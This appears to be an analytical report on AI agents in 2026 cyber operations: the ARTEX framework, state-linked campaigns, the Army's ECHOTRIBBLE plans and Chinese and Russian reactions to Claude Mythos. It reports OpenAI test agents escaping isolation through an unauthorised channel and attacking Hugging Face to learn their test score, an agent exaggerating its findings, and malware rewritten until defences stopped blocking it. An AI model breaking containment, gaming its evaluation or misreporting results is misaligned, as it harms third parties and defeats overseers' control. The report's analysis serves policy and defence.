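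Many of the 2026 campaigns used ARTEX, a network-testing program that an anonymous developer published in July. It equips a separate language model with tools, a shared record of what it has learned, and a planner that divides the work among several agents. The developer withdrew ARTEX in October because of misuse, but copies still circulate.

The largest known espionage campaign with ARTEX began on 17 October. Over 11 days, a Chinese-linked group that the American security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms providers, and American defence and semiconductor companies. The agents mostly ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek, and an operator gave them instructions in Chinese at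 decision points.

It is less clear how many of these attacks worked. CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside nine organisations in its report but told CyberScoop that about 140 had been compromised, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). The higher figure is about 70% of the targets and includes cases in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the attack had succeeded. Nine is the safer figure to quote, though it is probably too low.

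The campaign was fast. Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on hostile groups, said that a person at a keyboard typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. Many of those commands may have achieved nothing, so the command rate is a poor measure of effectiveness. Meyers also told Korean reporters that AI had mainly made existing methods faster and increased their scale, and that defenders who watch their networks closely can still detect the attacks (Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*).

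The cost was probably modest for a state. In one intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, the pieces of text that models process. Criminals resell stolen access to AI models for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens. At those prices, the tokens would cost $140 to $35,000, and a group running a model on its own computers might pay less.

In a smaller campaign, people and agents shared the work. Chinese-speaking hackers broke into educational institutions in Africa and Latin America by hand, explored for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks. After installing an agent, they needed only three or four days to gain control of the most powerful accounts. The Russian security company Kaspersky, which described the case, did not link it to any known group.

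### The warnings from Google and the FBI

In November 2026, newspapers around the world reported that AI was hacking with no human involvement. They based these reports on an FBI alert of 13 November and a Google study of 16 November. Many of the headlines went further than either source.

Google's Threat Intelligence Group found an exposed server that held stolen data and a program called exploit_agent. The program compared versions of popular web software from before and after each patch to work out which flaw it fixed, then wrote an attack and launched it. Google described this as the first time it had seen hackers automate both discovery and exploitation "without a human in the loop" (quoted in Help Net Security, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, 2026).

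A person had still built the system and given it access to several AI models. The operator was apparently interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. According to Enikos' *Google* (2026), Google put the general threat at a stage in which AI carries out several parts of an attack with at least one human operator. So Google had found one automated stage, but not a machine that started and ran a whole campaign by itself.

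The change was nevertheless quick. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) noted in September that Google, in its previous quarterly report, had "not yet observed" hackers using fully autonomous systems against real targets. Even after the Vapor Panda campaign, Google's Rohit Nambiar said there was no evidence yet of hacking without any human involvement (iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*). He attributed the campaign to unsophisticated hackers, whereas Meyers considered Vapor Panda a sophisticated group that could now attack many targets at once.

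An FBI alert warned that hackers had used the AI tool ARTEX since at least August and had sometimes gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The three-hour figure comes from Microsoft, according to Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* (2026), which also reports that the FBI did not blame any government or say how many victims there were in total.

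The most common error was to report attempted logins as successful ones in an October attack through ConnectWise, a company that provides backup services. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) said the attack had "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' systems. The FBI's statement, as quoted in Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026), mentions only "attempted authentication". The security company Huntress identified at least 162 compromised customers, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026). That is about 7% of the attempts, but still a serious breach. Microsoft attributed the attack to Storm-0940, another Chinese-linked group.

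### The Hugging Face attack and the problem of attribution

No human intended the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, unlike the campaigns described above. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of some 1,200 agents that it believed were isolated from one another and from the outside world. According to METR's investigation, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test would score them.

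The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI found on the 20th that its agents had probably been responsible. On 16 November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the incident, accusing it of inadequate safeguards and of misleading the public about safety. The company rejected the allegations and said it had strengthened its security, according to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026).

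For a week, the owner of the attacking machines apparently did not know they had attacked anyone. If the victim had been a Chinese power company during a crisis over Taiwan, Beijing would have traced the attack to American computers. Washington would have truthfully denied ordering it, but governments issue the same denials after attacks they did order. Washington could have offered the agents' records as proof, but these might have revealed how America's best models work, and Beijing might have suspected they were forged.

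The size of an attack is also becoming a poorer guide to who is behind it. A campaign against 200 organisations would once have suggested a state or a large criminal group. iAfrica reports that South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, most of them carried out with ARTEX. Other attacks on South Korean banks appeared to be the work of one Chinese-speaking criminal. A state that wanted to hide could use the same tool and models as these criminals, and investigators who found ARTEX on a network would learn little about who had sent it.

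But AI can also help investigators. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of Vapor Panda's operator instructing the agents. The suspect in the bank attacks typed a username and a home town into Claude, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026). People who hack by hand don't usually write down their intentions in plain language. A careful state could avoid leaving this evidence by running its own model and deleting the records, or it could plant a false transcript in a rival's language.

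### ECHOTRIBBLE

The US Army wants AI agents that attack other countries' computers. In *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, an article for The Intercept, Biddle (2026) described documents that Army Cyber Command had sent to possible contractors. They concern a programme code-named ECHOTRIBBLE, which would produce agents able to move through a network by themselves and "neutralize" targets.

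The US Army's AI agent programme is mainly for offensive missions, according to a question-and-answer document for contractors described in Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026). In the document, neutralising a target can mean disabling it permanently or temporarily, or deleting it. The Army wants the agents to copy themselves to other devices, contact their operators as little as possible, and delete themselves when they have finished. Operators could set conditions in advance for what to attack and where. According to the project's web page, the agents must "operate with minimal human oversight".

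These requirements make military sense, because messages between an agent and its base could reveal it. They would also make the agent hard to recall. If a ceasefire began while copies were spreading through an enemy network, the Army might have no quick way to stop them. A language model's actions are not scripted in advance, as Stuxnet's were, so a list of permitted targets might restrain it less reliably.

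The agents' route to a target could be as dangerous as the target itself. Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company, asked whether an agent might go through an American water utility and disable it because an enemy had hidden equipment there. William Marcellino of RAND doubted that current AI has the general knowledge of the world that lets a young marine recognise a bad idea. Both are quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents*. The UK institute's result for Astra partly supports their warnings.

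The Army does not appear to have a working ECHOTRIBBLE weapon. It assessed 65 proposals in early October. KultureGeek's *ECHOTRIBBLE* reports that the Army chose one candidate on 8 October for a future contract, but no other source appears to confirm the choice.

Army Cyber Command describes its present work much more cautiously. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that "all work right now is safeguarded with a human in the loop", according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). The command trains agents for jobs such as data engineering and network analysis, and staff check their output every day. Eubank's statement is consistent with the ECHOTRIBBLE documents because they describe something the Army hopes to buy, not its current practice. He also said the command would let agents do more on their own as they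 proved reliable.

At the same conference, Eubank said, "SI is real. It's here." SI stands for "super intelligence", which the Trump administration has adopted as its official term for AI in general. A foreign analyst who didn't know this could think an American general had announced that his country had built a superintelligence.

### Chinese and Russian equivalents

Nobody has leaked a comparable set of Chinese or Russian plans. Outsiders know about the two countries' operations mostly from victims, security companies, and American developers whose models the hackers used. This leaves a large gap, because a group that ran its own model against a well-chosen target could go unnoticed by all three.

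Chinese-linked groups have gone beyond asking chatbots for advice. In addition to the cases of GTG-1002, Vapor Panda and Storm-0940, Google found that one espionage group had used Gemini to design a system for observing a target and choosing what to do next. Google shut down the group's accounts while it was still building the system. In its November study, Google again reported that a Chinese-linked group was making its own attack software, probably for spying. In May, Google had described agents from a Chinese-linked group repeatedly probing a Japanese technology company for weaknesses, according to 聯合新聞網's *Google GTIG 發布 AI 威脅追蹤報告 攻擊者利用AI提升攻擊速度和規模*.

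These groups' interest in foreign ministries and defence companies suggests espionage. The groups might also be able to use the same agents to prepare attacks on power or transport networks, as Volt Typhoon did by hand, but nobody has publicly shown that they have done so.

There is less evidence about Russian operations. In 2025 Google reported that APT28, a group Western governments link to the GRU, had attacked Ukraine with a program that queried a language model for commands as it ran (Mynavi News' *AIを悪用するマルウェア登場、オンデマンドでコード生成* (2025)). Google thought the program was still in development. The program gave the hackers some flexibility, but it was far simpler than a group of AI agents planning an intrusion together. Russian comments on the exploit_agent server may mean its operator speaks Russian, but they don't show whether that person works for the state.

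Russia may not be far behind in autonomous cyber operations. Its hackers carried out some of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past decade without AI, and running an agent takes fewer advanced chips than training a leading model.

### Patching and the balance between attack and defence

A patch that repairs a software flaw also shows attackers where the flaw was. They can compare the old and new versions of the software and attack anyone who has not yet installed the patch. This used to take skilled work. AI is good at it because there is only a limited amount of material to search, such as the two versions of the code and the developer's notes. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* (2026) reports that Google gives this as the reason AI helps more with known flaws than with zero-days, which attackers exploit before a patch exists.

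Attacks on PaperCut, a program that manages printers, show how little time defenders may have. In late August hackers exploited two of the program's flaws together. Within a day researchers had used AI to produce working attacks, and four days later a hacker who was probably using AI attacked hundreds of organisations, according to OKDIARIO's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado* (2026).

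Most organisations repair flaws much more slowly. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that, over the year, organisations fully repaired only 54% of the flaws it examined in devices that connect company networks to the internet. The median repair took 32 days.

The faster an attacker can exploit a flaw, the more organisations are still exposed to it. Suppose that each day 10% of the organisations that still have a flaw install the patch. An attacker who needs 30 days would find about 4% of the original group still exposed, while one who needs four days would find about 66%, more than 15 times as many. If half the remaining organisations installed the patch each day instead, only about 6% would be exposed after four days, and the faster attacker would lose most of that advantage.

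The number of zero-day attacks has also risen. Google counted an average of eight a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, then 22 in August. One month doesn't establish a trend, and these figures don't show how many attackers used AI. Better detection could have raised the count.

Defenders have AI too, and they have some advantages. A software company can search its own source code for flaws before it releases a product, whereas an outsider often has to start with the finished program. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which followed the 2016 contest and ended in 2025, the finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 that nobody had planted. Google uses agents to reproduce a flaw, write a patch and test it before a person reviews the result. If such systems removed flaws faster than programmers created new ones, attackers would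 eventually have fewer to find.

Today's attacking agents also "trade stealth for velocity", according to Google, leaving traces that help defenders catch them. This makes them better suited to quick theft than to keeping hidden access for years, as Volt Typhoon did in American networks. Maschmeyer's trade-off between speed and the other qualities of an operation therefore seems to hold for now, although Google expects the agents to become stealthier.

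Agents can also be tricked. Amazon's decoy systems recorded ARTEX agents in October and early November, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026). Some of the agents were looking for stolen access to AI models, which was used to run more searches. In April the US Army held an exercise with technology companies that covered ways to lure and manipulate hostile agents (Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026)). An agent that exaggerates its findings, as Claude did for GTG-1002, might be easy to fool with false documents.

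But AI has given defenders extra work. Two patches for PHP, a language used on many websites, came out on 21 October. People then posted hundreds of supposed attacks that did not work. Most were probably AI-generated, but defenders still had to check them.

Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, argues that defenders will have to use agents themselves or fall behind. Google sells such a defence, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Still, his argument is hard to disagree with, because an intruder can gain privileged access in three hours and a security team may need longer than that to agree to disconnect a server. A defensive agent with permission to disconnect systems could respond in time, but it could also shut down a hospital or a railway by mistake, with no enemy involved.

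For the next few years, AI probably favours attackers against organisations that are slow to install patches, and may favour defenders who can afford to use it well. Dario Amodei gave a much more dramatic warning in September, saying that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. The largest campaigns described so far involved hundreds or a few thousand targets, with no reports of physical damage. But they used tools a few months old and models that were often not the strongest available.

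In a war, an attacker could target the defenders that are slowest to install patches. Power stations and water utilities often keep the same equipment for decades and cannot easily stop it to install a patch, and a small utility like the one in Littleton has few engineers. AI could write the patch in minutes, but the utility might still have to wait months for a safe time to shut down the pumps.

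## How China and Russia reacted to Claude Mythos and later American models, April to November 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. Mythos was far from a superintelligence, but its announcement is the closest real example of governments learning that a company in a rival country had made a breakthrough with military uses. The next seven months give some idea of how governments respond to such news.

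### First reactions in China

Anthropic said Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws in operating systems, web browsers and other software. One had gone unnoticed for 16 years in FFmpeg, which many applications use to handle video. The company gave a limited version of Mythos to a group of partners for defensive work. The partners it named, none of them Chinese, included Apple, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase.

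Few Chinese commentators dismissed the news of Claude Mythos as advertising, though they had some reason to, since Anthropic might soon sell shares and would gain from looking powerful. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated commentary from that month, describes the mood in the Chinese technology press as "slightly-grudging esteem". Claude is popular with Chinese programmers, although some Chinese users call it the "anti-China AI" because Dario Amodei supports limits on chip exports to China. One writer for the technology outlet GeekPark defended Anthropic's decision to keep the model from the public. These commentators were journalists and technologists, so their views don't show what Chinese officials believed.

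A sister publication, Founder Park, was more worried about access. It asked why Amodei would ever put Mythos on general sale if the model could find flaws on a large scale, since selling protection to approved companies might pay better. It also pointed out that laboratories trailing the leaders could not train their own models on the answers of a model they could not use, and would find it harder to learn how that model worked.

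Delaney thought China's confidence that it could catch up was one of the best reasons to expect no preventive attack from China. Chinese companies have kept up partly by copying American models. If American companies stopped selling their best models, China would have to steal them or do more of the research itself.

### The June export order and 360's answer

In June the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of a less powerful version of Mythos. The order applied to every destination and to all foreign nationals, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne (2026), so it also affected customers in allied countries. Anthropic already did not officially offer Claude in China, so the order probably mattered most to Chinese readers as a sign that Washington, too, regarded such models as weapons. It did not stop Alibaba's operators from copying Claude,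 and they were still collecting its answers in July.

On 5 June, *Самую закрытую модель Anthropic дали разведке* (Antipov, 2026), a report on the Russian site SecurityLab, relayed a Financial Times story that the US National Security Agency was planning cyber operations with Mythos. Skills that help a company repair software flaws can also help an intelligence service exploit them.

On 24 June the Chinese security company 360 presented what it called "China's version of Mythos". Its founder, Zhou Hongyi, told a conference in Beijing that a weapon able to change the balance of cyber attack and defence "cannot be held only by others". Of the company's two new tools, Tulongfeng looks for software flaws and Yitianzhen automates network defence. Zhou described finding flaws as useful for attack as well as defence.

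He also warned of "one-way transparency", meaning that Americans could use models like Mythos to examine Chinese software and important systems while Chinese companies had no model as good. For example, if power stations in both countries use the same control software and only an American agency can find its hidden flaws, the agency can quietly help American operators protect themselves and keep the flaws for use against Chinese operators. If the software's maker publishes fixes instead, Chinese operators can install them too, and the American advantage shrinks. The danger to China therefore depends largely on how many flaws American agencies keep secret.

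Reuters could not verify Zhou's figures for his own product, Tulongfeng. He said it had found 3,432 flaws, of which Chinese authorities had confirmed 105, or about 3%. The others may have been waiting for review, but some may have been trivial or false. Zhou sells security software, so he gains if customers fear Mythos and believe Tulongfeng can counter it.

His admission of weakness is more credible because it did not help his sales. Zhou said that Chinese models still had "a 20 per cent-30 per cent gap in base capability", though he did not explain how he measured it. He hoped 360 could make up the difference by giving a weaker model expert knowledge, databases of known flaws, and automated tools.

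This could work up to a point. If a strong model has a 40% chance of finding a particular flaw in one attempt and a weaker one has a 30% chance, two independent attempts give the weaker model a 51% chance. But the second attempt doubles the computing it needs, which is a burden in a country short of chips, and extra attempts don't help with flaws it can never find. Still, the October campaign in which Vapor Panda's agents ran mostly on DeepSeek suggests that a weaker model can do a lot with good tools.

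*Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026), an article on the trade site ChinaTechNews, reports that Zhou compared Mythos to an atomic weapon. It also reports that Xidian University had formed an alliance with other universities and with companies including Huawei and Alibaba to train cyber specialists, and that the alliance had opened a practice range for attack and defence. Projects on this scale usually take more than 11 weeks to arrange, so China would probably have started some of them without Mythos.

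### Chen Yixin's article

Chinese leaders were more diplomatic in public. At a conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi Jinping called for a "symphony of global cooperation" on AI (Ng and Chan, 2026, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*). Less than three weeks later, Stan (2026) wrote in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* that officials privately feared Mythos could become an offensive cyber weapon. Both accounts could be accurate, because a country that is behind in AI has good reason to ask for cooperation.

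The private worry became public on 13 September, when Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article in the journal of China's internet regulator. His ministry runs China's main civilian intelligence service and its secret police. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chen named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in both Chinese and English. He wrote that such models made it much faster to find flaws and develop malicious software, and that this seriously endangered China's critical information infrastructure.

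Chen did not claim that anyone had used either model against China. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, also notes that Chen said nothing about China's own offensive operations. Chen named only those two models, although OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra ten days earlier. He may well have written the article before then.

Chen listed six risks. The first was the threat to China's political system from people who use AI to spread rumours and stir up discontent, and the second was cyber attack. His list also included espionage, American technology controls and the effect of AI on military operations. Chen was writing for an official Chinese audience, and his article reads more like an argument for tighter security at home than a message to Washington. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada,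 Australia and New Zealand, had used similar language, warning that leading models could reshape cyber operations within months. By mid-September reports of software flaws had reached record numbers, but Martin found no matching rise in attacks.

A day after Chen's article appeared, China's internet regulator released a new version of its AI guidance, which treats "loss of control" as a core risk. The guidance is not law, and officials may have included the phrase without planning to slow anything down. Still, it is a small sign that some people in Beijing worry about the technology itself as well as who owns it. Delaney thought such worry about the technology could make a joint slowdown easier.

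### Russia's few public comments

Much less is known about Russia's reaction. On 2 November Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, said that AI was increasing the threat of cyber attacks and that government agencies therefore had to protect their digital resources better, according to RIA Novosti (2026). That is the clearest official Russian comment from the seven months. The Security Council or the defence ministry may have said more in private or in places that foreign journalists rarely read, so their apparent silence about Mythos is weak evidence of what they think of it.

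The SecurityLab article shows that Russian specialists knew about the model. In September Anthropic reported that a group whose methods matched those of Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to Russian intelligence, had used Claude at almost every stage of operations against Ukrainian officials, soldiers and diplomats. The hackers intercepted hotel Wi-Fi and took over WhatsApp accounts, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Пов'язана з РФ хакерська група використовувала Claude для кібератак проти України* (2026). They also built a system that detected when security software blocked their program and rewrote the program until it got through. If Anthropic identified the group correctly, Russian intelligence was using an American model while the Kremlin said almost nothing about the danger of such models.

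Russia was much more vocal about missile defence than about American AI models. When Putin visited Beijing in May, he and Xi condemned the planned Golden Dome shield as a threat to strategic stability, according to GDN Online. Their joint declaration treated AI as one of many subjects for cooperation, which Gulf Today (2026) said ranged from AI to the protection of rare tigers.

The contrast is striking because the shield does not yet exist, whereas Mythos had already found thousands of flaws. This contrast fits the expectation that American technology alarms Russia most when it threatens Russian nuclear weapons. But habit may explain part of it, because Soviet and Russian diplomats have objected to American missile defences since the 1980s and have their arguments ready, while nobody has an established way to object to a language model.

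### From the 2024 statement to a channel for AI incidents

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on one limit for military AI long before Mythos. In Lima on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House, quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. Nover (2024), in *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, described this as the first such agreement between the two countries.

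Two months before accepting such language, China had declined to sign a similar, non-binding text at a conference in Seoul attended by nearly 100 countries, Fortune (2024) reported. Neither text committed Russia, which the organisers had not invited to Seoul because of its invasion of Ukraine.

The Lima statement covers only the final decision, so either country could still let AI interpret radar data or recommend a launch. It doesn't forbid cyber attacks on the other side's nuclear command system. It doesn't provide for inspections either, and neither government could easily prove what software it had installed in a bunker.

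In April 2026, two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, researchers from an American think tank travelled to Shanghai and Beijing to discuss how people might lose control of advanced AI. They concluded that the United States and China had a shared interest in the issue, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing*. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggested that the two presidents could reaffirm the Lima statement at their next meeting and discuss how to handle AI errors in a crisis, perhaps through a hotline.

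Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The following Tuesday, six weeks after the Mythos announcement, Guo Jiakun of the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, the South China Morning Post reported. The Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation, according to *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says* (Tian, 2026). Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) also credits the meeting with a more pragmatic approach. Mythos probably made the talks more urgent, but both governments also wanted calmer relations for the sake of trade.

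Xi travelled to the United States in September. On 25 September the Americans announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Beijing called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, as it did in General Eubank's remark.

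An incident channel could be useful if American test agents accidentally broke into a Chinese company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did with Hugging Face's. Washington could tell Beijing what had happened before Chinese investigators drew their own conclusions, if the developer noticed in time and Beijing believed the explanation.

The two governments had planned another exchange by November, but the declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin agreed to that month doesn't mention the channel. The technological contest continued, and Washington announced its rules on remote access to chips on 16 November, three days before the presidents met again.

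### The Shenzhen declaration

Trump, Xi and Putin held the first summit between their three countries in Shenzhen on 19 November, during an Asia-Pacific economic meeting. Trump wanted to talk about reducing nuclear arsenals. China has long refused to negotiate about numbers of weapons, since it has far fewer than the other two. Peskov said that Russia was ready to discuss disarmament but that China opposed putting it on the agenda, according to Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026). Vedomosti (2026) reported that Beijing wanted each leader to read a prepared statement, while Trump's staff wanted a freer discussion.

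An agreement on AI looked like a possible compromise. On 11 November the South China Morning Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that Chinese, Russian and American officials were discussing a joint commitment to control the use of AI in nuclear command. This would have let the leaders announce a nuclear agreement without giving up any weapons, and would have brought Russia into an agreement like the one from Lima. But Fakti.bg's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals* added that Moscow was wary of formal limits that might reduce its freedom of action, and that the three countries had not agreed on a text.

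Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher at the Moscow institute IMEMO, told Lenta.ru (2026) that the report was not credible. The report claimed that Beijing had offered to discuss nuclear transparency, but he said China had never shown interest in the subject. He also saw no point in presidents discussing AI in nuclear forces, because no country was ready for serious openness and fine slogans would raise more questions than they settled. He thought working discussions at the United Nations were enough. He has a point about openness, but the Lima statement shows that leaders can agree on a principle without it.

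The newspaper's reporting had been doubted before. In November 2023 it reported that Biden and Xi were about to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons and in the control of nuclear warheads. Breaking Defense (2023) noted that neither country had shown any sign of accepting a binding ban, and the two presidents agreed only to talk about AI. A year later they adopted a weaker version of the nuclear pledge, so the report may have been premature rather than baseless.

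The Shenzhen declaration does not mention AI, either in the full text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) or in the Russian version published by Interfax (2026). In its first three points, the leaders committed to reforming the United Nations, planned to increase supplies of refined fuel, and warned the International Criminal Court not to abuse its jurisdiction. In the fourth, they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and the spread of nuclear weapons.

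*'No winners in nuclear war'* (Hilotin, 2026) reported that the leaders had also pledged closer cooperation on AI. The declaration contains no such pledge, though the leaders may have said something similar at the meeting. *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Arms Control Association, 2026) lists subjects from the Chinese account of the meeting and from Putin's press conference, and AI is not among them. When Daily Sabah reported on the summit, China and the Kremlin had published the declaration but the White House had not.

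It is unclear why the AI idea disappeared. Russia may have blocked it, the officials may have run out of time, or the idea may never have got beyond an early draft. The leaders did not attempt much on other subjects either. Putin conceded that the declaration was not ambitious and that nobody would be forced to comply with it (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

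The new nuclear dialogue could still take up AI. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that governments may find it easier to cooperate on AI in nuclear forces than on other questions about AI or nuclear weapons. That is plausible, because a false alarm could harm all three governments. But the dialogue has no date, and China declined to continue nuclear arms control talks with the United States after meeting in November 2023, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. The Arms Control Association saw a possible opening in Xi's statement at Shenzhen, which left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it would negotiate.

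### Predicted and observed responses

The table compares what writers on AI rivalry expected with what became public between April and November 2026.

| Response | What theorists expected | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal | An early choice for both countries, which have skilled spies | No theft of Mythos's weights publicly known | No theft of Mythos's weights publicly known |
| Copy | Likely for China, and difficult for Russia without Chinese help | Mass collection of American models' answers, and 360's claimed equivalent of Mythos | Plans for AI cooperation with China, but no known equivalent of Mythos |
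| Harden | Likely for both | New defensive tools, training alliances and a practice range | Peskov's call for better protection of government systems |
| Sabotage | Likely only if a rival seemed close to dominance | None publicly known | None publicly known |
| Bargain | Possible, but hard to verify or enforce | AI dialogue and incident channel with the United States | Part of the new nuclear dialogue, and reportedly wary of limits on AI |
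| Threaten | Possible, though the rival might suspect a bluff | No known threat over Mythos | No known threat over Mythos |
| Strike | Very unlikely | None | None |

The clearest Chinese responses to Mythos itself are 360's tools, which Zhou presented as an answer to it, and Chen's article. Copying American models is the best-documented response, but Chinese companies were already doing it before April, so it reflects how China competes in general more than how it reacted to Mythos. The evidence of copying no longer comes only from Anthropic. American intelligence agencies warned that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and others might have sent millions of requests to GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to train their own models, according to 24tv.ua's *Российские хакеры привлекли ИИ Claude, чтобы похитить данные об украинских дронах*.

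The table contains no evidence for the claim behind MAIM that the great powers already restrain one another by threatening sabotage. This does not refute the claim, because Mythos was not a bid for dominance and successful sabotage might have stayed secret.

### Theft and sabotage that nobody reports

Some of the empty entries in the table are more reliable than others. Everyone would know if China had bombed an American data centre, but its spies could have copied Mythos in secret. Anthropic might not have noticed, or might have told only the government. Volt Typhoon and the makers of Stuxnet both stayed hidden for years.

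Suppose an observer in April thought there was a 50% chance that a foreign intelligence service would steal Mythos by November, and a 20% chance that such a theft would become public by then. If no theft had been reported by November, the observer should lower the estimated chance that one had occurred only to about 44%.

Sabotage would be harder still to recognise. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, so even a company that investigated every failure might miss one caused by sabotage. If hackers had gained access to a laboratory to sabotage it later, there would be no damage to notice yet.

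### Why a superintelligence might provoke a different reaction

Mythos was better than earlier models at a kind of work that China and Russia already did well, and Chinese companies expected to catch up. It did not threaten to end China's independence or disarm Russia. In the earlier example of two states dividing a prize, a state lost 4.05 to a rival's superintelligence. If a model like Mythos cut the state's share only from 0.5 to 0.48 in each of the same nine periods, the state would lose 0.18. A state that expected to lose 1 in a war would have no reason to start one, even if it was certain that every report about the model was true.

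Beijing also learned about Mythos in an unusually gentle way. Anthropic itself announced the model, described what it could do and set out to get software flaws repaired, including in software that Chinese people use. A government close to superintelligence might say nothing. Its rivals would then hear from spies, who might know that something important had happened but not what the system could do. Those rivals would have to decide how to respond with less information than was public about Mythos in April.

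Chinese officials also had diplomatic reasons to avoid a public quarrel over one company's product, because Trump and Xi had three substantial meetings in 2026 and extended their trade truce in November. By contrast, news of a breakthrough during a blockade of Taiwan would reach people who were already preparing for war.

Rivals might also react no more strongly to a superintelligence than they did to Mythos. Zhou compared Mythos to an atomic weapon in June, but by September there was no sign of a great increase in attacks. Officials who have heard several such warnings may discount the next one, much as officers at NORAD grew used to false readings. A rival might then be slow to respond even to a real breakthrough, which would reduce the danger of a preventive war but leave less time to negotiate.

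Finally, nobody is publicly known to have used Mythos to damage anything in China. The NSA may have used it to spy on China, and Chinese agencies might have missed this or kept it secret. If part of a Chinese power grid had failed in August and investigators had blamed an American model, Chen would probably have written a very different article.
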